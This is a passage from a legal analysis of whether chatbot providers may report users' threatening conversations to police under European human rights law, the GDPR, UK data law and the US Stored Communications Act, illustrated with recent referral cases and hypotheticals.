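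The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life, and ordered it to pay him €3,000. The Court reasoned that a criminal offence has little deterrent effect if nobody can identify the offender, and that the state had to make an effective investigation possible. It said internet users must have a guarantee of privacy and free expression, but that this guarantee "cannot be absolute and must yield on occasion" to the prevention of crime or the rights of others.

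The judgment is the best authority in European case law for the view that a provider's promise of confidentiality can be overridden. It shows that Article 8 does not bar all disclosure of what people write online. It would also count against a law that never let the police obtain a chatbot conversation, even when a child was in danger.

The judgment supports wider reporting less than its advocates might like. Someone had already committed an offence against a known victim, and the advertisement was public. The police were asking the provider for a name, so the case concerned compelled disclosure. Nobody suggested that the provider should have searched its customers' private messages for possible offenders. The Court also assigned the legislator the task of balancing privacy against the protection of victims, and warned against imposing an impossible or disproportionate burden on the state.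 Letting each company set its own reporting threshold, even a sensible one, is hard to reconcile with giving that task to the legislator.

### What the UN expects of companies

The UN addresses companies directly in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles are not a treaty and create no legal duties of their own. They state that businesses should respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government does. Under the Principles, a company should publish a commitment to do so, investigate how its activities could harm people, act on what it finds, report on its efforts and help to put right any harm it causes or contributes to.

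For a chatbot company, this would mean studying the effects of a referral system before expanding it. The company would estimate how many harmless users would have their conversations reviewed, and consult groups likely to suffer from mistakes, such as people with mental illness. It would also consider who receives the reports, because the same angry sentence about a president might lead to a polite visit in one country and years in prison in another. OpenAI's reports to the FBI have led to arrests abroad. OpenAI offers no way to contest a referral, which would count against it because the Principles call for a remedy when a company has contributed to harm.

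The Principles cover the right to life as well as privacy. Under them, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible, and murder meets both criteria. Someone at OpenAI who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 could have cited the Principles as readily as a colleague who opposed reporting it. The Principles give a company a process for deciding and some idea of what to weigh, but no threshold for reporting.

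### The right to life and the Osman test

The right to life is the main counterweight to the protections above. Article 2 of the European Convention requires states not to kill unlawfully and, in some circumstances, to protect people from each other. The leading case on the duty to protect is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, and in 1988 he shot the boy's father dead and wounded the boy. The family argued that the police had ignored months of warning signs.

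The Court held that Article 2 requires the police to act if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person or persons from someone else's criminal acts. They breach it if they fail to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have averted the risk. The family lost this part of the case because they could not show that the police knew, or should have known, at any stage that lives were at such risk. The Court added that the police must respect suspects' rights, including those under Article 8, while preventing crime. The Human Rights Committee has since read a comparable duty into the Covenant's right to life, covering reasonably foreseeable threats from private persons.

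In June 2025 OpenAI's staff knew what the Tumbler Ridge user had written, but the police did not. If the same thing had happened in a Convention state, the company's knowledge would not have triggered the *Osman* duty, which depends on what the authorities knew or ought to have known. "Ought to have known" covers signs that officers overlooked or failed to follow up. Extending it to text on a private company's server that the police had no reason to think existed would be a large step. It would make the authorities answerable for every threat in every private mailbox, the sort of impossible burden that the Court refuses to impose.

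A family bereaved by such an attack could also argue that the state should have passed a law requiring AI companies to report serious threats, just as Finland should have passed a law letting the police identify the author of the advertisement. This argument does not depend on who knew what. But a reporting law would go far beyond what *K.U.* required, since Finland only had to let the police pursue a known offence. A court would probably leave the choice to parliaments.

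A company's referral changes the legal position because the police then know about the threat. If European police received a log as detailed as the one in the Palm Beach County case and did nothing, and the man then killed his ex-girlfriend, they could well be in breach of Article 2, particularly as the Court expects a prompt and thorough risk assessment in domestic violence cases. Officers therefore have a strong legal reason to respond forcefully to reports, including those that turn out to be harmless.

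Many reports will be vaguer than that, but the Convention can still require the police to act on them. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland*, a student had posted material online before he killed people at his school. The posts contained no specific threats, and the Court held that the authorities did not have enough information to suspect a real and immediate risk to life, so Finland had no duty to give the victims personal protection. The Court still found that Finland had violated the right to life, because the posts cast doubt on the student's fitness to own a gun and the authorities had not taken his gun away.

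Under the ruling, police who receive an alarming but unspecific chatbot conversation may have to check whether the writer owns a gun and consider removing it, even if the text could not justify an arrest. Temporarily taking a licensed weapon is also much less intrusive than an armed raid.

The *Osman* test sets out when the police must act, not when a company may report, though it is easy to misuse in debates about reporting. A state can allow reports of risks that are less immediate or have no identified victim, as long as it can justify the resulting interference under Article 8. Someone who opposes a referral therefore has to show more than that the threat fell short of *Osman*.

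### The Strasbourg arrest under Article 8

France is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so its authorities would have to justify each thing they did to the man in Strasbourg over his question to ChatGPT. No court is known to have examined their conduct, and the public record lacks several facts that could affect whether it was justified.

France's involvement began when the FBI's alert reached the Pharos portal. Officials interfered with the man's private life when they read his question and used it to find him. Protecting an agent's life is a legitimate aim, but the legal basis is less clear, because Pharos normally handles public posts of illegal content and the man typed his question privately to a chatbot. French police may have had another power to act on an urgent warning, but the published accounts do not identify one. It is also unclear from those accounts whether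 the police received the whole conversation or only one question.

It would also help to know whether OpenAI or the FBI started the process. Christakis lists the case among those in which a provider referred a user to the police, but the FBI may have found the exchange itself. If OpenAI volunteered the text, the first state interference came when the FBI received it. If the FBI searched for it, a government was searching private chats before anyone had reported a danger. The Convention does not bind the US, and France would be responsible for the FBI's conduct only if it had a part in it.

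The arrest bears more on the right to liberty under Article 5 of the Convention than on privacy. Article 5 allows an arrest on reasonable suspicion of an offence, or when it is reasonably necessary to prevent one. The later decision to drop the case does not make the arrest unlawful, because the Court looks at what officers could reasonably believe at the time. They knew that the man had said he wanted to kill an agent of any of three services and had asked for help getting a weapon, but he had not named a particular person. To judge the arrest, a court would need to know which offence the police suspected, how long they waited after the message and what they checked first.

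Article 8 also protects the man's home, which the police searched. In a preliminary inquiry, French law generally requires the occupant's consent or a judge's authorisation for a search, but it gives the police wider powers when an offence has just occurred. Which rule the officers used is not public. Whether the search was necessary is arguable. It was the quickest way to find out whether he was armed, but someone who asks how to get a gun may well not have one yet, which suggests the police had time to make inquiries before sending in a tactical unit. If officers already knew about his psychiatric history, they might have considered bringing a doctor, but they might also have thought him less predictable.

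His hospitalization against his will must be justified separately, because it restricted his liberty as well as his private life. Since *Winterwerp v. Netherlands* (1979), the Court has required objective medical evidence of a mental disorder serious enough to warrant confinement. Neither a chat log nor a history of past illness can supply that evidence. The doctors may have found an acute crisis, in which case the report may have got him treatment he needed. Their findings are private, and the length of his stay and the outcome of any review by a judge are also unknown.

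The French authorities may still hold his conversation with ChatGPT. If they do, keeping it after prosecutors dropped the case is a continuing interference, and the reasons that justified reading it in April 2026 may no longer justify keeping it.

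## Which ground in European data protection law lets a company tell the police?

Unlike the human rights treaties, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies directly. It applies to a chatbot provider that has an establishment in the EU or offers its service to people there. Under the GDPR, the provider is the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 6 requires a controller to have a lawful basis for everything it does with the data. The six bases are consent, a contract with the user, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh.

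Scanning a conversation, reading it and sending it to the police are separate uses of the data, and a legal basis for one may not cover the others. For example, a company might be allowed to report a particular murder threat to the police even if it had no right to run the scan that found it.

The most important judgment on these bases is *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the EU's Court of Justice delivered on 4 July 2023. It arose from a German order that stopped Meta from combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites without the users' consent. Meta defended the practice under nearly every heading of Article 6, and one of the aims it cited was sharing information with law enforcement. The Court therefore had to comment on that aim, although the case did not involve reporting a threat to the police.

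### Consent and contract

Consent is a weak ground for telling the police, even though every user accepts the provider's terms. Under the GDPR, consent must be free, specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. A user who typed a plan to kill someone could withdraw consent before the company called the police. In *Meta*, the Court added that users must be able to refuse uses of their data that the contract does not need without having to give up the service. Users planning violence could therefore switch off a scan meant to detect them.

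The contract with the user is no better a ground for telling the police. The Court held that a use of personal data must be "objectively indispensable" to the service the user signed up for, and that mentioning the use in the contract is irrelevant in itself. A chatbot can explain a tax form or draft a letter without anyone calling the police, so referrals are not necessary to the contract even if a clause permits them.

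A public task is an even less likely basis. The Court doubted that anyone had entrusted a business like Meta with one, and the same doubt applies to a chatbot company.

### Scanning and human review

The most plausible legal basis for scanning and reviewing conversations is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, sets out a three-part test. The company or a third party must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. The rights of the person whose data is processed must not outweigh the interest, considering the nature of the data, the possible consequences for that person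 and what they could reasonably expect. The company should do and record this assessment before it starts processing.

A chatbot company can meet the first part fairly easily, because it has an obvious interest in keeping its product from being used for violence. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, also offers some support. In a report on its consultation about how the DSA fits with the GDPR, the EDPB (2026) noted that respondents welcomed its confirmation that legitimate interests may support voluntary searches for illegal content. The analogy with chatbots is imperfect, because how far the DSA covers them is disputed and a violent fantasy typed in private may not be illegal.

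Necessity and balancing are harder to satisfy. *One-stop-shop Case Digest Legitimate interest* (McIntyre, 2026), written for the EDPB, reviews decisions by European regulators, two of which are useful comparisons. Worldcoin, which identifies people by scanning their irises, wanted to keep the iris codes of users who had closed their accounts, so that anyone banned from an online service could not return under a new identity. The Bavarian regulator accepted the aim but objected that this put every user "under general suspicion", when Worldcoin could have checked with the services whether a particular person was banned. In Lithuania, a marketplace secretly made some users' posts less visible. The regulator accepted that keeping out abusive users could be a legitimate interest, but found that the secret method failed both the necessity and balancing tests.

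A chatbot company can answer the Bavarian objection better than Worldcoin could, because there is no list of dangerous users to consult and the company can find threats only by examining messages. The method still matters, since checking each message for signs of violence and discarding the result when there are none is much easier to defend than profiling a user's moods over several months. In *Meta*, the Court objected to processing so extensive that users might feel continuously watched.

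The legal case for human review depends heavily on what users expect. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis compared five chatbots and found that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warns users of this in the interface. He recommends a notice in the interface and, where feasible, telling users when a conversation goes to a reviewer. A provider that added the notice would be more honest and in a stronger legal position, since it could say that users knew.

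### A legal obligation

The company's safest basis for disclosing the conversation to the police is a law that requires the disclosure. Article 6(1)(c) covers processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation, and in *Meta* the Court named it as the basis on which a private company may process data to help law enforcement.

The legal obligation in Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR must come from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American reporting duty does not count. The law must also pursue a public interest and be proportionate. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the DSA's duty to keep minors safe on online platforms can support processing on this ground if the platform shows that the processing is necessary and proportionate. The EDPB does not think the duty justifies storing every user's age permanently. A company relying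 on a duty to report threats would have to meet the same test. Article 18 of the DSA and some national duties to report planned crimes might qualify, but it is contested whether they apply to chatbot companies.

If a law permits a company to report a conversation but does not require it to, the company cannot rely on legal obligation as its ground for telling the police and needs a different one.

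### Vital interests

Article 6(1)(d) of the GDPR allows a company to process personal data when this is necessary to protect the vital interests of the user or another person. Under Recital 46, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the GDPR, a vital interest is one that is essential for someone's life. This includes the interests of a person a user threatens to kill and of a user who is about to kill himself, but not those of a shop owner whose windows a user plans to break.

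Recital 46 also states that when the life at stake is not the user's own, a company should in principle rely on vital interests only if no other legal basis manifestly applies. This is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's position that Article 6 has no hierarchy, and recitals are not binding. The restriction may matter little in practice, because if lawyers cannot agree whether a report to the police fits under legitimate interests, then no other basis manifestly applies.

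Vital interests is a natural ground for reporting a concrete emergency, where a life is in danger and the police may be able to save it but need to know who is threatening whom. But the Court held in *Meta* that a social network cannot invoke the protection of life "in a purely abstract and preventive manner" to justify processing like Meta's. The recital on vital interests gives epidemics, natural disasters and other humanitarian emergencies as examples, and the Court read them narrowly. Scanning millions of harmless conversations in case one contains a threat looks very much like abstract prevention. The company should therefore rely on legitimate interests for the scan, and on vital interests only for the rare message that the scan finds.

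A company that wants to save a suicidal user for the user's own sake should rely on vital interests rather than legitimate interests. Legitimate interests can belong to the controller or a third party, but McIntyre notes that the person whose data it is does not count as a third party. The last-resort sentence does not prevent the company from relying on vital interests here. In this respect, Article 6 makes it easier to report a risk of self-harm than a threat of murder, whereas OpenAI says it reports threats to others and not self-harm. The GDPR's extra rules on health data, discussed below, remove much of that advantage.

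### Recital 50 against the *Meta* ruling

Recital 50 appears to settle the matter in the company's favour. A controller that notices possible crimes or threats to public security and passes the relevant data to a competent authority "should be regarded" as pursuing a legitimate interest. The recital covers reports in "individual cases or in several cases relating to the same criminal act" or threat. The only express exception is for reports that would break a legal, professional or other binding duty of secrecy. Chatbot companies owe their users no professional secrecy, although a company that promised in a contract never to disclose conversations might have created a binding duty.

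In paragraph 124 of *Meta*, the Court considered the aim of sharing information with law enforcement to prevent, detect and prosecute crimes. It held that this aim is "not capable, in principle, of constituting a legitimate interest pursued by the controller", because the aim was "unrelated to its economic and commercial activity".

These two texts are hard to reconcile, and the Court did not try to do so. According to the extracts from the judgment in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a page by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the Court set out Recitals 46, 47, 49 and 51, among others, but not Recital 50. Nobody can tell from the judgment whether the Court thought the recital irrelevant to Meta's practice, disagreed with it or overlooked it.

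*European Court of Justice in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay between EU competition* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, says in its headline that the ruling "challenges reliance on legitimate interests" for disclosures to law enforcement. On the strictest view, the ruling overrides the recital, because a recital is not binding and the Court has the final say on what Article 6 means. A company would then have to show a legal obligation or a threat to someone's life before it could report anyone.

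There are less drastic ways to reconcile the texts, and they lead to different limits on what a chatbot company may report.

One way to reconcile the judgment with recital 50 is by scale. Meta was collecting and linking the data of enormous numbers of people, and the Court's formal answers are about "such processing", while recital 50 is about individual cases. This reading also fits what the Court said about vital interests, where it objected to prevention in the abstract. But in paragraph 124 the Court rejects the aim itself, at the first part of the test, before considering how much data is involved. If helping the police is not a legitimate interest when a company uses a billion people's data, it is not obvious why it becomes one when the company uses one person's. The words "in principle" leave room for exceptions, but the Court gave no example of one.

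Another approach is to read the Court's words about commercial activity literally, so that a company could still report crimes that affect its own business, as a shopkeeper does when reporting a thief. The EDPB evidently thinks that some such reports survive the ruling, because it accepted in its 2024 draft guidelines that a company's interest in reporting fraud to the police could, under strict conditions, outweigh the suspect's rights. Regulators have also accepted some interests that link safety to a company's own business. McIntyre's examples include rating taxi passengers to keep drivers safe. A chatbot company could argue that a user who plans a murder with its product endangers its business, at least by exposing it to lawsuits. That argument is persuasive when the chatbot has helped him choose a weapon, but less so when he has used it as a diary, because the company has then only learned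 of a danger that would exist without its product. If damage to reputation is enough, almost any company could connect almost any crime to its business, and paragraph 124 would rule out very little.

The best argument, at least where there is a known target, is that the interest belongs to the victim. Article 6(1)(f) covers the interests of third parties, whereas paragraph 124 is about an interest "pursued by the controller". In *TK v. Asociaţia de Proprietari* (2019), an earlier case about cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the Court accepted protecting the co-owners' property, health and life as a legitimate interest. A woman whose former partner is planning to stab her has at least as strong an interest in the police finding out.

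The decisions that McIntyre reviewed show how far this can go. Flightradar, a Swedish aircraft-tracking service, relied on the interests of the people and organisations that use its data. The Swedish regulator accepted this in general but, citing *Meta*, apparently gave no weight to police use of the data in criminal investigations. In a Dutch case, a woman who livestreamed her village relied partly on the municipality's interest in watching a bridge. The court held, in essence, that she could not rely on the interest of a public body that was not allowed to invoke legitimate interests itself. By that logic, a chatbot company cannot rely on the interest of the police in solving crimes. The objection does not apply to the interests of a potential victim, who is not a public authority.

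The EDPB expects a company to point to a specific third party, not to the public at large, whose interests are normally for legislators to protect. An argument based on that person's interests would not cover a report about tax evasion or drug use, or one whose only purpose was to have the user punished for something already done. A lawyer for the user might still object that every crime has a victim, so the argument lets a company evade paragraph 124 by relabelling its reports, but these limits mean it could not do so for every report.

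No court or regulator is known to have applied any of this to a chatbot referral. The final version of the EDPB's guidelines, adopted on 10 November 2026, has a separate subsection on telling the authorities about possible crimes and threats, in its chapter on how legitimate interests apply in particular contexts. The new version may make regulators a little more deferential. *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (Wery, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, reports that regulators should not unduly replace a controller's judgment with their own when the controller has acted reasonably. That helps a company when the balancing is close, but not when its interest was never legitimate, because legitimacy is a question of law.

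### Health, beliefs and crimes

A company that has found a basis in Article 6 may still be barred by Article 9, which prohibits processing especially sensitive data unless a listed exception applies. Such data includes information about health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, which people often discuss with chatbots. In *Meta* the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Applied strictly to conversations, that rule would be a serious problem for scanning as well as for referrals.

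Article 9's exception for vital interests is much narrower than Article 6's because it applies only if the user is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. The standard example is an unconscious patient. Someone planning an attack is usually capable of consenting to a report and would refuse. A suicidal user may or may not be capable of consenting, and a reviewer would find it hard to tell from text alone.

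The more promising exception is for reasons of substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Whether the company can report therefore depends partly on each country's law. In Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, section 41 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows a company to use data, including sensitive data, for a new purpose when this is necessary and proportionate for preventing crime. It is debatable whether a rule this general has enough safeguards to satisfy Article 9.

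A company can avoid some of the difficulty by leaving out personal details the police don't need. The police need to know if a user has a knife, but they rarely need to know his religious views. Deciding whether to include health information is harder, because omitting a user's illness to protect his privacy could make an encounter with the police more dangerous for him.

Article 10 also restricts data about criminal convictions and offences, which private companies may process only if EU or national law authorises it. It is unclear how much of a threatening conversation this covers, because the conversation may reveal only a plan to commit an offence, or lead a reviewer only to suspect one. The uncertainty extends beyond chatbots, and IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, has asked for clarification of which crime data fall under Article 10. Irish law provides authorisation in section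 55 of the same Act, which allows such data to be processed where necessary to prevent injury to someone.

### Automated decisions and telling the user

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A report that may bring armed police to someone's door would very likely have such an effect. If software flagged a conversation and sent it straight to the police, the company would need the user's explicit consent, a contract that made the decision necessary, or a law that authorised it. It would have fewer options if the conversation contained sensitive data.

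OpenAI has people review such cases, which should take its referrals outside Article 22 if the review is real. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself be the decision when the person who receives it draws strongly on it. Reviewers therefore need the time and authority to disagree with the classifier. One who approves everything it marks as dangerous, a case every few seconds, might not be enough to keep a referral outside Article 22.

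Under Article 13, the company must also tell users why it uses their data, its lawful basis for doing so, any legitimate interest it relies on and who may receive the data. Wording such as "to protect our rights or the safety of others" may be too vague to meet this requirement. McIntyre found that a lack of specificity was one of the most common mistakes companies made, and regulators have held that a vaguely described interest can both fail as a lawful basis and breach the duty of transparency.

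A European user who hasn't been told about a report can ask the company whether it made one. The right of access in Article 15 covers the actual identity of the recipients of the user's data, as the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023). National law can restrict that right while an answer would harm an investigation, but this reason for silence usually weakens with time. Users can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds, such as a credible plan to kill someone.

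### Reports that go to the FBI

In the Brazilian case, and probably in the Strasbourg one, a conversation reached the local police through the FBI. For a European user's data, this route requires more than a lawful basis, because the GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU.

Article 48 deals with requests for data from foreign courts and authorities. The National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* (2025) reports the EDPB's view that such a request is not in itself a lawful basis or a ground for transfer. In its 2024 draft on legitimate interests, quoted in JD Supra's *GDPR*, the EDPB said that the user's rights would usually override a company's interest in avoiding sanctions for refusing a foreign police request.

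Article 48 does not apply when a company volunteers a conversation, because nobody has demanded it. It becomes relevant if the FBI reads the report and orders the European company to hand over the rest of the account.

The volunteered report still needs a ground for transfer. The EU's adequacy decision for the United States covers only American companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework, so it does not cover the FBI. That leaves the exceptions in Article 49. The one for vital interests again requires that the user be incapable of consenting. Another permits transfers for important reasons of public interest, if EU law or the law of a member state that governs the company recognises that interest. Preventing murder should qualify, though the exception was not designed for a standing arrangement. A last exception, for a company's compelling legitimate interests, applies only to transfers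 that are not repetitive and affect few people, and the company must inform both the regulator and the user.

A provider may instead have sent the conversation to its American parent company, under the Framework or a standard contract, long before anyone flagged it. The parent then makes the report under the American rules on emergency disclosures. Much of the reporting probably happens this way, but the European company remains responsible for what it told users and for the arrangement it set up. Calling the police in the country where the threatened person lives would be legally simpler and often faster.

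### The British shortcut

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a seventh lawful basis, recognised legitimate interests, which has been in force since 5 February 2026. Parliament's list of these interests includes preventing, detecting or investigating crime, responding to emergencies, protecting public security, and safeguarding children and adults at risk. A private company whose processing is necessary for one of these does not have to weigh it against the user's rights.

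In Britain, the argument about Recital 50 is largely settled. Parliament has declared that preventing crime is a legitimate interest, even for companies whose business is unrelated to it, and a 2023 Court of Justice judgment does not bind British courts. The report must still be necessary, and the company must send no more than the purpose requires. The rules on sensitive data and automated decisions also still apply, though the Act relaxed those on automated decisions.

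The new basis suits someone who has seen an urgent threat and should not have to spend an hour on a balancing test before calling the police. It suits routine scanning less well, because the balancing test requires a company to consider the harmless users whose conversations it will also process. The British list removes that duty for any scan the company can show is necessary for preventing crime.

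### A named ex-partner, a knife and a Saturday

Suppose a man in Cologne tells a chatbot that he has bought a hunting knife and will kill his ex-partner, whom he names, when she comes home from work on Saturday. The provider is established in Ireland. Its software flags the message on Thursday evening, and an employee reads it and the messages around it.

The provider can defend the scan and the review under legitimate interests if it has told users about them and limits their scope. It should rely on vital interests for the report, because an identifiable woman's life may be in danger within two days and the police could protect her better than any warning inside the chat. It can also cite her interest in staying alive as a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), in case a court later reads vital interests narrowly. The provider does not have to choose between Recital 50 and *Meta* to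 reach this result.

Even so, Article 9 complicates giving the woman's name to the police, who cannot protect her without it. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), that the name of someone's partner can be sensitive data because it may reveal the person's sexual orientation. The provider cannot use the vital-interests exception in Article 9, because the man is able to consent, even though he obviously won't. It has to rely on substantial public interest and a law such as section 41 of the Irish Act. The rules as written make the answer harder than it should be, though it would be absurd if they prevented the report, and it is hard to imagine a regulator fining a company for making it.

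The provider should send the report to the German police, which avoids any transfer to the United States. It should include the threat, the names, the day, the knife and whatever identifies the account, with enough of the surrounding conversation for officers to judge whether he means it. It can leave out his questions from last spring about a skin complaint. Once the danger is over and the police have no objection, the provider should tell him what it did.

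The man might instead give no name or day, and write only that he has bought a hunting knife and that someone is going to pay for what they did to him. He may be just as dangerous, but a report would lose most of its legal support. Article 6(1)(d) does not expressly require a name, and a threat to stab people at a particular railway station could satisfy it. But in this case the reviewer cannot say whose life is at stake or when, so a report would come much closer to the abstract prevention that the Court rejected. The provider also has no specific third party whose interest it could invoke. It can rely only on its own interest in reporting possible crimes, and Recital 50 and paragraph 124 conflict on that interest.

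Necessity is also harder to show, because there is no deadline and the provider has time to try something milder than calling the police. The chatbot could ask what he means, discourage him and point him to a crisis line, and the provider could suspend his account. The reviewer might also read his earlier conversations to find out who "someone" is. Those could reveal a clear threat like the one above, or show that he is writing a crime novel. But reading them intrudes further on someone who may only have been venting, so the provider must be able to justify it from what it already knows, and the knife is probably enough.

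If the search finds nothing more, a cautious lawyer in Dublin would advise against calling the police, while a lawyer in London could more easily advise calling them because of the new British legal basis. OpenAI loosened its published criteria to cover cases where the user hasn't mentioned a target, means or timing. In the EU, these are therefore the cases where the legal basis for reporting is weakest.

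## When does US law let a company disclose a conversation without being asked?

American law is more lenient than the GDPR about such reports. The main American statute lets a provider read what is on its own servers and restricts only what the provider may disclose.

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. At the time, existing law barely covered messages held on a company's computers, and Congress feared that people would avoid new services if the operators could show their messages to anyone. The Act therefore forbids companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of their customers' communications (18 U.S.C. § 2702). It also forbids them from volunteering other customer records, such as names and IP addresses, to the government. Users can sue a provider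 that breaks these rules.

Section 2702(b) lists the exceptions that let a provider disclose the contents of a communication. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, point out that Congress even included an exception for delivering a message to its addressee. They infer that the list is complete and courts should not add to it. The exceptions that matter most for proactive referrals cover reports of child sexual abuse material, emergencies, consent, and the provider's own rights or property.

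### The emergency exception

Section 2702(b)(8) lets a provider give a governmental entity the contents of communications related to an emergency if the provider believes in good faith that the emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious physical injury and requires disclosure without delay.

"Good faith" is about what the provider honestly believes. The emergency exception Congress added in 2001 required the provider to believe "reasonably" that there was an emergency, but Congress changed this to good faith the following year. A reviewer who sincerely mistakes a crime novel for a murder plan is therefore probably protected, even if a more careful reader would have recognized it as fiction. The exception doesn't protect a company that doesn't believe there is a danger, so OpenAI's managers could not honestly have relied on it for the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 unless they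 had come to share their employees' fear of real violence. It is also doubtful whether a provider "believes" anything when its software sends a report that no person has read.

The Act does not define "emergency". The 2001 version required "immediate" danger, but Congress removed that word in 2002. A user who has bought a rifle for an attack but has not chosen a date can therefore present an emergency.

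The danger must be of "death or serious physical injury" to "any person". That person can be the user or a stranger nobody can yet identify. Financial loss or a fire that threatens only an empty warehouse does not qualify. Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share data to prevent serious harm to property, but it would need a different legal exception to disclose the contents of a chat for that reason.

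"Without delay" is easiest to apply when the police already know about a case and could seek a warrant, because the provider can consider whether waiting for one would take too long. When a company reports a conversation on its own initiative, the police don't know the conversation exists, so the relevant delay is the company's own. A company that leaves a flagged threat in a queue for three weeks will find it hard to argue that the report could not wait.

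The last condition limits how much the company may send. Communications "relating to the emergency" would include the Palm Beach County man's messages about his ex-girlfriend's schedule and his guns, but not his tax questions from the same month. Conversations about his mental health are harder to classify because they might help officers judge the danger.

These conditions do not require a named target, a method or a time. OpenAI's looser criteria are therefore easier to defend under the American exception than under the GDPR, as long as the reviewer honestly believes there is an emergency.

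The exception is stricter about who can receive the report. The Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so the exception does not cover sending contents directly to police in Brazil or France. This may be why OpenAI took its concerns about the Brazilian farmer to the FBI. To send a chat directly to foreign police, a US company needs another exception, such as consent.

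Under Section 2702(b), a provider "may" disclose but is never required to. OpenAI would not have broken the Act by staying silent about the Tumbler Ridge account, even if every manager had expected a shooting. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes amending the statute to make it clearer that key exceptions allow disclosure without requiring it.

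Nobody has to tell the user about an emergency disclosure, and no judge reviews it. The Act does require the Attorney General to tell Congress each year how many accounts had their contents disclosed to the Justice Department under this exception, and to summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases that the department closed without charges. Those summaries could provide some evidence about mistaken reports, but the requirement does not cover reports made only to a county sheriff.

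### Consent and the provider's own interests

A company can also disclose a conversation with the user's consent, and a court may find that consent in a privacy policy. The clearest example is the litigation over Carsten Rosenow, who used Yahoo and Facebook messages to arrange paid sex with children in the Philippines. Both companies reported him, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. He sued them for disclosing his messages.

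In *Rosenow v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025), Judge Hayes of the federal trial court in San Diego dismissed Rosenow's claims under the Act. He held that the exception for child abuse reports covered the disclosures to the national clearinghouse for child abuse material. He also found, as an alternative ground, that Rosenow had consented to the disclosures to all government bodies. Facebook's 2010 policy said the company might share information, including with government entities, when it believed in good faith that this was necessary to prevent illegal activity or imminent bodily harm.

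Hayes acknowledged that consent must be actual and that a policy must tell users about the specific practice. A company cannot rely on consent if a reasonable user could plausibly read the policy as not covering the disclosure. In an earlier case, another court found that a statement that Facebook might use people's information for "data analysis" was too vague to show that they had consented to having their messages scanned for advertising.

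By this reasoning, the user who asks ChatGPT how to hide income could have consented to a report about his taxes when he accepted OpenAI's broad privacy policy. But he could reply that the company's narrower safety notice would lead a reasonable user not to expect one. Google's and xAI's policies are weaker evidence of consent because they do not list the police as a possible recipient.

The ruling therefore gives companies a reason to write broad policies, because a clearly worded clause could allow reports that the emergency exception does not. Under the GDPR, however, accepting such a clause would not count as valid consent.

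The exception for protecting the provider's "rights or property" is less useful for reporting threats. The House committee that considered the bill in 1986 had in mind interests such as intellectual property and freedom from theft of services. Hayes extended the exception to removing unlawful activity from a platform, although Rosenow had barely contested the point. A chatbot company could argue that a user planning a murder is misusing its product, but it can usually end the misuse by closing the account. Telling the police protects the victim, which is the purpose of the emergency exception.

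As Cheon and colleagues note, a provider may also give the police the contents of a conversation if it obtained them inadvertently and they appear to pertain to a crime. This covers a confession that an engineer comes across while fixing a fault, but not threats found by a system that the company built to look for them.

### Does the Act cover a conversation with a machine?

These exceptions matter only if the Act's ban applies to chatbots. The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive communications, as email does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* suggests that a chatbot may be both, since it transmits prompts and replies and stores them as a chat history.

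One objection to applying the Stored Communications Act to ChatGPT is that the user is communicating with OpenAI's own machine. If a man writes a threatening letter to a company, the company is its recipient and can show it to anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, a 2015 report for Congress, notes that the Act does not cover government access to records held by a party to the communication. The Act's consent exception also allows disclosure if either the sender or the addressee consents, so if OpenAI is the addressee, it could arguably consent to its own disclosure.

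Pell and Salgado reply that an electronic communication doesn't need a second party. They argue that Congress expected people to upload data for their own use, either to store it or to have a computer process it (quoted for Stanford students in Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*). A prompt is such an upload, so its text counts as protected contents. The definition of a remote computing service supports their argument, because a business that sent its payroll figures to a computing company in 1986 was also dealing only with the provider's machine.

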